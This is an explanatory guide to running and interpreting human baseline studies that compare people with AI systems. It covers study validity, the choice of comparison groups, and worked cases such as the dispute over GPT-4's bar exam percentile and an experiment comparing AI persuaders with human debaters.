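# How to Run and Judge Human Baselines for Comparing People with AI Systems

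## What a human baseline is and where the guidance comes from

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a set of tasks, which researchers use as a reference point for an AI system's score on the same tasks. Depending on the study, participants may use a web browser or textbooks, but not the AI system being tested. Claims that a model has reached "human level" or beats the average expert depend on a human baseline, as do some of the judgements AI companies make about whether a model has become dangerous.

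Suppose a research team writes 100 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. One group of biologists answers them unaided and gets 40% right. An AI system alone gets 80% right. Another group of equally skilled biologists gets 55% right using the AI system. These invented scores illustrate three measures that people often confuse: human-only performance (40%), AI-only performance (80%) and human-with-AI performance (55%).

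A human baseline study measures the difference in performance between an AI system alone and people alone, which in this example is 40 percentage points in the system's favour. A human uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance. In this example, people with the system do 15 points better than people without it. Both results would be correct, but a reader who saw only the uplift result would think the system was a modest aid, while one who saw only the baseline comparison would think it was twice as good as a biologist.

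Surprisingly, these biologists scored only 55% with a tool that gets 80% of the questions right. They may have overruled correct answers or not known how to ask. The second explanation came up in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, for which Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift in a complete novice, because the novice could not use the tool, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

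*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every study of harmful uplift measure human-only, AI-only and human-with-AI performance, and it defines two ratios for comparing them. With scores of 40, 80 and 55 respectively, the uplift ratio divides human-with-AI performance by human-only performance, giving 55/40, or about 1.4. The synergy ratio divides human-with-AI performance by the higher of the other two scores, giving 55/80, or about 0.7. A synergy ratio below 1 means that the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, which in this example is the AI.

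When scores are percentages, the human-only score limits how high the uplift ratio can go. If people score 40% unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, because the highest possible score is 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. That ratio is possible only if unaided people score 20% or less. If they score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a wholly new capability.

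A comparison between people alone and an AI system alone is non-interactive, meaning that no participant works with the system being evaluated. The biologists' 40% can therefore be compared with the score of next year's model without recruiting more biologists, provided the questions have stayed secret and the claim is still about the same sort of person. An uplift result cannot be reused this way, because each new model requires a new group of participants.

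"Uplift" has several meanings, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects some of them. RAND, the American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute applied the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI access does not improve people's performance.

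### Control conditions and baselines

Researchers also use "baseline" to mean different things. Vaccaro and colleagues use it for the group that works without AI in an uplift experiment. Paskov and colleagues call that group the control condition and use "baseline" for something else.

In their usage, a control condition is the comparison group within a single study, which researchers need to identify the causal effect of the AI system. A baseline is a reference point for putting effects in context and comparing them across studies or over time. For a human baseline, that reference point is based on what people can currently do or how they currently work.

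If the team randomly assigned its biologists to the two groups, the 40% in the example is the control result, and subtracting it from 55% gives the effect of AI access. The same 40% becomes a human baseline when someone compares it with the AI system's 80%.

A control group has to resemble the group with AI access in everything except that access, which random assignment achieves on average if there are enough people. A baseline group has to resemble the people mentioned in the claim and take a test comparable to the one the AI system took. Random assignment can't ensure this, since nobody can assign a participant to be an AI system. A study can therefore have an excellent control condition and a useless baseline. If the team had randomised 200 first-year students, it would have a sound estimate of how access to the AI system affects first-year students' performance, but no evidence about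 whether the system outperforms biologists.

Control conditions "without AI" also vary. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described some controls that allowed only basic internet search and others that gave access to human experts or alternative software. One practitioner cited studies of Copilot, a coding assistant. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot arrived, so these studies measure its gain over autocomplete and any other tools the programmers were using. Baselines also go out of date. As AI features spread through ordinary software, the way people work changes, and an old baseline becomes less relevant to the comparisons decision-makers want to make.

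### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists sort the ways a study can mislead into four kinds. The scheme grew out of the psychologist Donald Campbell's work in the 1950s, and Campbell, William Shadish and Thomas Cook gave it its standard form in a 2002 textbook. They designed it for experiments about causes, so it needs adapting slightly to fit a comparison between people and an AI system.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users claim it measures. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that an image classifier often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people usually have more freedom in naming what they see. If people in a baseline can type whatever they like but researchers mark their answers against the classifier's list, a person who gives a sensible name that isn't on the list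 gets no credit. The baseline was meant to measure only the ability to recognise objects, but the score also depends on knowledge of the list.

**Internal validity** is the degree to which a difference found in a study is due to the cause claimed for it. For a baseline, the claimed cause is that one score comes from people and the other from an AI system. Contamination, the use of AI by participants who are supposed to work without it, reduces internal validity because part of the human score then comes from AI. If a quarter of the unaided biologists had copied the AI system's answers, the group's average would have risen from 40% to 50%, and the system's lead would have shrunk from 40 points to 30. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating of this kind than in a drug trial, where participants in the control group probably cannot get the drug.

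**External validity** is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how people perform on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning. Its participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and the paper states that its average describes such workers at that rate of pay. The average might have been different if participants had been paid only for correct answers, had faced more time pressure or had come from a broader sample. A reader who quotes the figure as "human performance" on these puzzles, despite this caveat, is generalising well beyond the data.

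**Statistical conclusion validity** is the degree to which the data are sufficient, and properly analysed, for the claim made from them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, describe a study that claimed better-than-human performance for an image classifier. The human side of the comparison consisted of one annotator. With one person there is no way to estimate how much people differ from each other, and so no way to tell whether the classifier beat people or merely beat this person. (The same baseline is in trouble on external validity.)

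Paskov and colleagues leave statistical conclusion validity out of their analysis because their interviewees described difficulties in defining, identifying and generalising effects, not in estimating them. That is reasonable for a summary of interviews, but omitting it would be a poor choice for human baselines, because many of the weak ones in Cowley and colleagues' paper lack a measure of variation between people, or even a count of participants. *Principles and Guidelines* keeps all four kinds of validity and adds a fifth principle, which covers transparency and whether others can repeat and verify the work.

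These virtues conflict. Biologists who work at their own desks for a week with internet access are doing something close to their real job, but they can also use a chatbot at any time. Giving them locked-down laptops in an examination hall prevents this, but the result then shows only how biologists perform under exam conditions. Paskov and colleagues found the same tension between realism and control throughout their interviews.

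### What baselines are for

The simplest use of a human baseline is to help readers interpret an AI system's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. If a system scores 80% and biologists score 40%, the system is far ahead of them, but if they score 98%, it makes ten times as many mistakes as they do. Developers can also compare a new model with older ones, which *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls relative capability assessment. That report is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop advanced AI. Comparing models helps developers judge whether the new one is riskier than the old one, but it doesn't show how any of them compares with a person.

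Baselines are also the evidence for claims of superhuman performance, but the baselines behind such claims have been poorly documented. Stanford University's AI Index Report, an annual survey of the field, stated that some language models outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, though it warned against taking such results to mean that AI had surpassed human ability in general. Cowley and colleagues traced the human scores behind such claims and found gaps in the published accounts. Different sources omitted the number of participants, how they were recruited, the variation between them, or details of the task.

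The habit has continued since SuperGLUE. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers' reports on new models may describe a score as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. The average score of undergraduates is a very different standard from the average score of working virologists.

The most consequential use is in risk thresholds, the levels of capability at which a company commits to extra precautions. Many published commitments concern uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create biological threats, and Anthropic's promise to identify models that "significantly help" individuals to deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testing for uplift requires a control condition, but other thresholds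 concern the automation of expert-level work and require a human baseline.

With the invented scores, whether a threshold is crossed depends on its wording. The AI alone scores 80% and an expert working alone scores 40%, so a threshold of "matches an expert working alone" is easily crossed. A threshold of "doubles what an expert can do" is not, because an expert using AI scores 55%, well short of the 80% needed. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that many thresholds also leave open whether the human in the comparison may use AI. If AI use is allowed, the bar in the example rises from 40% to 55%, and it will presumably keep rising as the tools improve and people get better at using them.

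### The guidance that exists

Very little of the published guidance is mainly about human baselines. One exception is Cowley and colleagues' framework, which they wrote for machine learning researchers without expecting them to train as psychologists first. It covers task design, piloting, recruitment, analysis and reporting. Its worked example is a one-shot learning task, in which participants must learn from a single example, and much of its practical advice concerns crowdsourcing websites. It suits short perceptual tests better than work that takes an expert a whole day. Judging by its title, *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, a 2025 work by Kevin Wei and colleagues, is also mainly about human baselines. Paskov and colleagues cite it where they define the term "human baseline".

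Firestone's article compares people with machines for a different purpose, which is to work out when a difference in behaviour reveals a difference in underlying ability. His cases come mainly from image classification. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) work in the same area in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, and *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) applies the approach to tests of "human-like" AI. These writers use human data as evidence about how a system works. Their advice on fair testing is also useful to someone who needs a human standard for a model to meet, but they say little about matters such as which experts to hire.

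RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) has the widest intended readership. "GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI, the term used in the European Union's AI Act. The document is for companies whose models present what the Act calls systemic risk, and which must meet specific evaluation requirements under the Act. It is also meant for outside evaluators, academics and policymakers who have to judge whether an evaluation was rigorous. RAND compiled practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, drawing on machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics, biology and other fields. It grouped them by stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The suggestions cover uplift studies, benchmark evaluations and evaluations of any type. Human baselines have no separate category, so a team planning one has to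 use the benchmark and general suggestions.

STREAM is a reporting standard whose first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risk. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Baseline performance is one of its six groups of criteria. The standard addresses how fully a company has described its baseline, and a company could in principle give a complete description of a bad baseline.

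*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 guidelines for randomised trials in which some participants get access to AI and others do not. It does not cover comparisons between people alone and AI alone, though most of its material on recruitment, contamination and sample size also applies to them.

Official and industry documents deal with evaluation more generally. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* covers practices common to safety evaluations in any area of risk. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes both red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "expert capability assessment" from its scope. For evaluations of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2 from the US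 National Institute of Standards and Technology.

| Document | Year | Intended user | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone | 2020 | Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers, engineers | Design, interpretation |
| Funke and colleagues | 2021 | Researchers who compare human and machine perception | Design, conduct, interpretation |
| Cowley and colleagues | 2022 | Machine learning researchers | Design, piloting, recruitment, analysis, reporting |
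| RAND | 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, outside evaluators, policymakers, academics | Design, implementation, execution, documentation |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2025 | Developers and evaluators of frontier models | Choice of assessment type |
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | 2025 | Developers who write model reports, third parties who assess them | Reporting |
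| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | 2026 | Researchers who run or assess randomised trials, standard setters | Planning, conduct, analysis, reporting |
| NAAIMES | 2026 | Testers of AI systems | General evaluation practice |

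## Choosing the claim and the people who can test it

To test the claim that a model "is better than humans," researchers must first specify who the humans are, what tasks they do, what resources they may use, how much time they have, and which summary of their scores to compare with the AI system's.

In the invented biology test, biologists scored 40% and the AI system scored 80%. A claim specific enough for a study to disprove would be that the system answers more of the 100 questions correctly than the average molecular biologist with five years of laboratory experience, who has one day and can use textbooks and a web browser but no AI.

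### The five parts of a testable claim

The choice of people sets the standard that the AI system has to beat, and "humans" covers both first-year students and their lecturers.

The choice of tasks limits what a result can show. Working out why an experiment failed is a small part of a biologist's job, so a win on these 100 questions doesn't show that the system is better at biology. If the team chose only unusually hard failures, the result may not hold even for ordinary failures.

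Resources include reference books, software and colleagues. Biologists tested without a web browser will probably score lower, even though their skill in biology hasn't changed. If the claim is about how people perform at work, the people tested should have roughly the resources they would have there.

The time experts get includes preparation as well as the test itself. An expert who is told the topic three weeks ahead has a large advantage over one who first sees it on the day, even if both get an hour to answer.

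The choice of summary statistic matters because people's scores differ. Suppose five biologists score 20%, 30%, 35%, 45% and 70%. Their mean is 40% and their median is 35%. An AI system that scores 60% beats both averages and four of the five biologists, but not the best one. Whether it is "superhuman" depends on whether the writer meant better than the average biologist or better than the best.

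Researchers should settle all five parts before they see any results. Otherwise they can pick the comparison group or the summary that gives the most striking answer, perhaps without noticing. Preregistration, which means filing the study plan before collecting data, lets readers check for this.

### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

The best-known dispute over a comparison group concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI announced that the model had scored in around the top 10% of test-takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, looked for the source of that ranking, because the exam's organisers publish no percentiles and OpenAI cited no source. The closest match he found to OpenAI's figure was an unofficial chart from a February exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300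 out of 400 at the 90th percentile, two points above GPT-4's 298.

February is a bad month for this comparison because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking the exam. Converted to the Uniform Bar Exam's scale, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 ranks at about the 68th percentile among July candidates.

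Some July candidates are repeaters too, about 23% nationally, so Martínez also estimated the model's rank among people taking the exam for the first time. He had no official distribution of their scores. He assumed a bell curve with an average of 287.6 and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York, using the formula

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the average score, and z is the pass mark's position on a standard bell curve, calculated from the share of people who fail. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score is about 10 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

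To compare the model with qualified lawyers, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. In his model 31% of first-timers fall below it. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers, including that 31%, so it beat 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the figure in his conversion table for a score of 300.)

| Comparison group | GPT-4's estimated percentile |
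|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | About 90th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th |

A single rank also hides large differences between the parts of the exam. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 ranked at the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice questions and at the 15th on the essays. People also take the exam without books, whereas the model had been trained on a huge amount of text, so Martínez argues that it effectively sat an open-book exam.

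The researchers who first examined GPT-4's performance rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His lower estimates depend on assumptions, such as that scores follow a bell curve and that New York's pass rate holds for the whole country. But the drop from the 90th to the 68th percentile comes from replacing the February chart with the July one, so it doesn't depend on those assumptions.

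Even the 45th percentile compares GPT-4 with people who had just passed an exam they had spent months preparing for, not with practising lawyers. A lawyer with 20 years of experience might do worse on the exam but much better in court. The simpler claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam was better supported, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark, and checking that doesn't require a sample of people.

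### Which population to test

In the bar exam case, the human scores already existed. A team that collects its own scores has to choose which group of people to test, and groups differ greatly in how much they cost to test and in which claims their scores can support.

| Population | What a win for the AI system can support | Cost and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General public | It does better than ordinary adults on tasks that need no training | Low pay and fast recruitment through online panels |
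| Trained non-specialists, such as students, trainees or scientists from a neighbouring field | It does better than people who know the basics | Moderate pay, but the team has to define "trained" |
| Working professionals | It does better than people who do this work for a living | High hourly rates and little free time |
| Leading experts | It does better than some of the best people available | Few candidates, long notice, small samples |

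The right baseline group depends on the decision the result will inform. If a company has promised extra precautions once a model matches an expert virologist, a baseline from the general public can't show that the model has reached that level, however large the sample. Untrained people would guess at most of the questions, and a model could beat them just by knowing the vocabulary. The public is a sensible group for tasks that anyone can attempt, such as visual puzzles.

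Leading experts are the most informative comparison group when the AI system wins. When it loses, the result is harder to use, because a system that loses to the ten best people in a field might still outperform nearly everyone else in it. A team that expects the system to lose should also test ordinary professionals.

### Testing experts and non-experts together

Testing people at two skill levels shows where a system falls between them. It also helps check the questions. If specialists do no better than people with general training, the test probably doesn't measure specialist skill, and outscoring the specialists on it is little evidence that a system has that skill.

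Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. They collected 50 difficult medical images, each with a single clear diagnosis, and gave all of them to four board-certified radiologists, four radiology trainees and five AI models. A correct diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half. The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, got 30%.

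The radiologists' score alone shows that GPT-5 was far behind experts. The trainees' score shows that it was also behind people still learning the job. The wide gap between the two human groups suggests that the test measures expertise, but the team deliberately chose cases that separate novices from experts, so the gap is larger than it would be on an ordinary day's scans. With four people per group, one unusually good or bad participant also changes the average noticeably.

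Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported a newer Google model's results on the same cases. The model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs in a mode that allows more computation. The team could reuse the human scores because it had kept the images private. It announced that a general-purpose model had overtaken trainees for the first time.

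That announcement depends on the trainees' 45%, which conflicts with other numbers in the original paper. Datta and colleagues also report the trainees' scores by scan type: 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on plain X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these average 56%, whereas the same calculation for GPT-5 gives its reported 30%. If 56% is correct, Gemini's 51% was below the trainees' score and its 57% was level with it. Both Gemini scores were well below the radiologists'.

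The methods section also omits how the team recruited the eight readers, how long the readers had, and whether they could look anything up, so parts of the claim remain open.

A second version of the test shows that the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of people. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the results for 200 cases and 16 models. Models had to rate their confidence. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. On this measure the radiologists got 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model got 758. On plain accuracy, the strongest model nearly matched the radiologists. A writer could fairly report either that AI is close to radiologists or that radiologists are clearly ahead, provided the report names the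 measure.

ForecastBench, which asks people and AI systems to estimate the probability of future events, also has two human reference points, the general public and a group of superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters, but models had already overtaken the public. The institute later reported that models had likely matched the superforecasters, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but warned that the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially.

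Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the comparison because the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, whereas current AI systems answer entirely different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment adds uncertainty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but its objection is a good one. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should help to settle the matter.

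### Finding and screening participants

Once a team has chosen a population, it needs a sampling frame, which is the list or source from which it draws participants. For molecular biologists, this might be the membership list of a professional society, which leaves out everyone who never joined. If the team invites 200 members at random and 30 take part, its sample is the 30 who had time and were interested in the study. Readers need both numbers to judge how selective the process was.

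Busy specialists often decline to take part. Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 experts, and 16 agreed to an interview of about an hour. A baseline on difficult tasks can take much longer.

Many teams skip the list and recruit whoever is easy to reach, which gives them a convenience sample. Most of the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees used convenience samples, recruited through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Such a sample can still be informative when the gap between the people and the AI system is large. If 30 biologists from three nearby universities all score between 30% and 50% and the system scores 80%, a random sample of biologists would be unlikely to outscore the system. If the system scores 45%, the choice of universities could determine whether the biologists or the system score higher.

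Online panels offer samples that match the national population on characteristics such as age and sex. These samples are better than the first 100 volunteers, but the participants are still people who signed up to do paid tasks on a website. Matching them on age doesn't make them typical in their patience or their skill with computers.

#### Screening for skill

Credentials, such as a degree, a licence or years in a job, are the easiest way to screen for skill, but they may have little to do with the task. A qualifying test measures skill more directly, but some people will pass by luck. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten true-or-false questions, about 55 will get at least eight right and appear skilled, but they would average about five on ten new questions. The team should therefore measure its chosen participants on new questions and leave the qualifying scores out of the baseline.

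For recruiting on crowdsourcing websites, Cowley and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of completed tasks and a minimum share of acceptable past work. They also recommend including a few easy questions with clear answers to catch inattentive participants. In their own study, they excluded anyone who had done one of their laboratory's earlier tasks, because those people might have seen similar images.

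Teams should write down their exclusion rules in advance and base them only on these easy questions. A team that drops people for doing badly on the main test is measuring the average of those who did well instead of the average participant.

#### Matching questions to specialists

A biologist who is an expert on plant viruses may know little about yeast genetics. Suppose the 100 invented questions cover four specialties equally, and each biologist gets 70% right in their own specialty and 30% right in each of the other three. Their overall score is (70 + 30 + 30 + 30) / 4 = 40%. The AI system's 80% is 40 points higher than the score of a biologist who answers every question, but only 10 points higher than that of specialists who answer only the questions in their own specialty.

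Both comparisons are legitimate. The larger gap matters to someone deciding whether to consult a general biologist or the AI system about a random problem. The smaller gap matters for a claim that the system exceeds expert knowledge. To test that claim, the team should give each participant only questions from their own field. It must then score the AI system on the same questions, in the same proportions. In the RadLE study, every radiologist read all 50 images, which came from six areas of medicine, so the 83% describes radiologists working across the whole field. Specialists who read only images from their own area might have done better.

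#### Why the research team should stay out

Cowley and colleagues advise researchers against taking the test themselves, even when they are the nearest available experts, because team members have systematic biases about how to do the task, which could skew their scores. Team members may also have seen the answers or know which kinds of trick the question writers like, and they usually have a stake in the result. Colleagues who reviewed the questions are unsuitable for the same reasons. Team members can still try out the test to find confusing instructions, as long as their scores don't count toward the baseline.

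### Debate champions, canvassers and an AI persuader

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, put unusual effort into finding strong human opponents. In four preregistered experiments, members of the public had a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group that chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

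| Human persuaders | Number | How the team chose them | Hourly pay | Effect compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | UK-representative sample from Prolific, a crowdsourcing website | £12 | 4.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Staff of a UK fundraising firm | £140 | 6.9 |
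| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | £30 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | Elite debaters who returned for about eight hours of coaching | £30 | 9.7 |

AI systems had an effect of about 13 points in the same analysis, more than any human group. They led random laypeople by 8.2 points and the uncoached debaters by 4.6. If the team had tested only laypeople, critics could fairly have said that the AI systems had just beaten amateurs.

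The selection of skilled laypeople is a good example of how to screen for skill. In the tournament, 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and the researchers invited roughly the top 10% to the main experiment. They then measured this group again in new conversations, so lucky tournament results didn't inflate the final score.

The canvassers' results show that impressive credentials don't guarantee a strong baseline. They had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, yet they did no better than the tournament winners from the general public. Most of that experience was presumably spoken, and typing to a stranger about government policy is a different job. The researchers also let the debaters vote for the ten positions they expected to argue best, then used those positions for every group. This was a good way to match the tasks to the debaters, but it didn't help the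 canvassers.

The fourth experiment was closer to the canvassers' usual work. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Compared with control, 18 canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. Because this task suited the canvassers much better than the policy conversations did, its result is stronger evidence that the AI system was more persuasive than they were.

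Recruiting such people is expensive. At 14 minutes per conversation, hourly pay comes to about £32,000 for the canvassers' 975 policy conversations and about £3,000 for the random laypeople's 1,108. The debaters' paid preparation, at about eight hours each, adds around £13,000. These rough sums exclude bonuses and waiting time.

Resources and time mattered more than which humans took part. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' pace and message length, their lead over coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The study therefore supports the claim that AI systems working at their own speed out-persuade champion debaters in text, but not that they argue better sentence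 for sentence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared individual persuaders with the AI. None of their 318 individual estimates was higher than the AI average, which answers the objection that a few exceptional people might have outperformed it. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points, because most of the effect of both human and AI persuasion had worn off.

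The study did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or anyone the audience already knew and trusted, and the researchers note that such people might do better. The participants also did not speak aloud or meet face to face, so the phrase "in text-based dialogue" in the paper's title is an important part of the claim.

### When the right people are out of reach

Sometimes the people a claim is about can't or won't take part. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers who study misuse can't recruit actual attackers, so they use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints are different. In other fields, the right people exist but cost too much. One of their interviewees wanted to study AI use in legal work but recruited law students because the budget didn't cover practising lawyers.

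The simplest remedy is to change the claim to match the people tested. If they were second-year law students, the claim should be that the system outperforms second-year law students at reviewing contracts, not that it outperforms lawyers. The group's name should appear wherever the result does, including the abstract and the press release, since many readers will see nothing else.

A team that can afford a few people from the target group can use them to check a proxy group. For example, 60 law students might answer 100 questions, and six paid lawyers might answer 20 of them. If the students get 50% of those 20 right and the lawyers get 65%, the students' scores probably understate lawyers' performance, by very roughly 15 percentage points. Six lawyers are too few for a precise estimate but enough to reveal a large gap.

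Knowing which group is stronger is sometimes enough to draw a conclusion about a group that wasn't tested. GPT-5 did worse than radiology trainees, so one could safely infer that it would also do worse than qualified radiologists, even if none had taken the test. But when a later model beats the trainees, that result doesn't show whether it can match the radiologists. This reasoning also depends on ranking the groups correctly, and many people would have wrongly expected professional canvassers to beat amateurs from a website.

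Researchers can also use existing records, such as the scores that exam boards hold for thousands of people. These cost the researcher nothing, but the bar exam dispute shows that someone still has to find out who those people were.

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking subject experts and decision-makers, before a study starts, how well its tasks represent the real ones. A team using a proxy group could ask them the same about its participants. The team can also record in advance what it would conclude from each possible result, which makes it harder to call law students "legal professionals" if the AI system wins and "only students" if it loses. If everyone agrees that the proxy is poor, it is better to report no human baseline and explain what other evidence is available.

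How much a proxy group leaves unproven depends on why the real group is missing. Law students may do better or worse than practising lawyers, by an unknown amount, because they may remember more exam material but have handled far fewer real contracts. Testing a small sample of lawyers could show which matters more. No such check exists for attackers. A model that outperforms biology students over an afternoon hasn't been compared with a group that has months to work, money to spend and a trained scientist among its members.

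## Giving people and AI systems a comparable test

Even with the right people, a team can spoil a comparison by testing them under different conditions from the AI system. Suppose the biologists in the invented example answered the 100 questions from memory in one afternoon, while the AI system could search the web and had five attempts at each question. The system's 40-point lead would combine the effects of skill, web access and extra attempts, and nobody could tell how much each contributed.

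Testing people and AI systems under identical conditions often makes the comparison fair, but they are so different that the same conditions can hold one side back more than the other.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb but made a slip.

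Psychologists who study infants and animals rely on this distinction because their subjects can't explain themselves. Firestone gives the example of babies, who stare longer at an object that seems to float in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. They may drop the toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

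Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so his vocal tract can't have been the only obstacle.

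Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction between performance and competence to AI. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers apply the distinction unevenly. When a language model does well, researchers question whether it has the ability, but when it does badly, they tend to conclude that it doesn't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the mistake of treating failure as proof of inability with the false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that other people can be wrong. A child may fail because she misunderstood the question, and a model because it can't answer in the required format.

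### Firestone's three routes to a fair comparison

Firestone describes three ways to keep such obstacles from determining the result of a comparison. His examples involve image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures with terms such as "cat" or "school bus".

One way to make a test comparable is to give machines some of the limits people have. An image classifier receives the exact value of every pixel, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes. This difference may help explain why changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Some researchers took such errors as proof that machines process images very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and searched for changes that still fooled them. To make these classifiers call a cat a dog, the changes had to add features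 that looked doglike to people too. People who saw the altered picture briefly also called it a dog.

Another way to make the test comparable is to give people the same constraints as the machine. Some classifiers confidently label a pattern of meaningless noise as a crossword puzzle, which no person would do unprompted. But the classifier has to pick a label from its list and can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of the same labels, they chose the classifier's label more often than chance would predict. This shows that the answer format caused some of the disagreement, though it doesn't prove that people and classifiers see the patterns alike.

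The remaining way to make a test comparable is to adapt the task to each group, which can mean giving people and machines different materials. In one study, researchers cropped photographs to find the smallest patch from which people could recognise an object. Below that size, people's accuracy dropped sharply, while the classifiers' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers concluded that people rely on distinct visual features and classifiers don't. But they had chosen the patches using people's results. When Funke and colleagues chose patches using a classifier's results instead, its accuracy dropped just as sharply.

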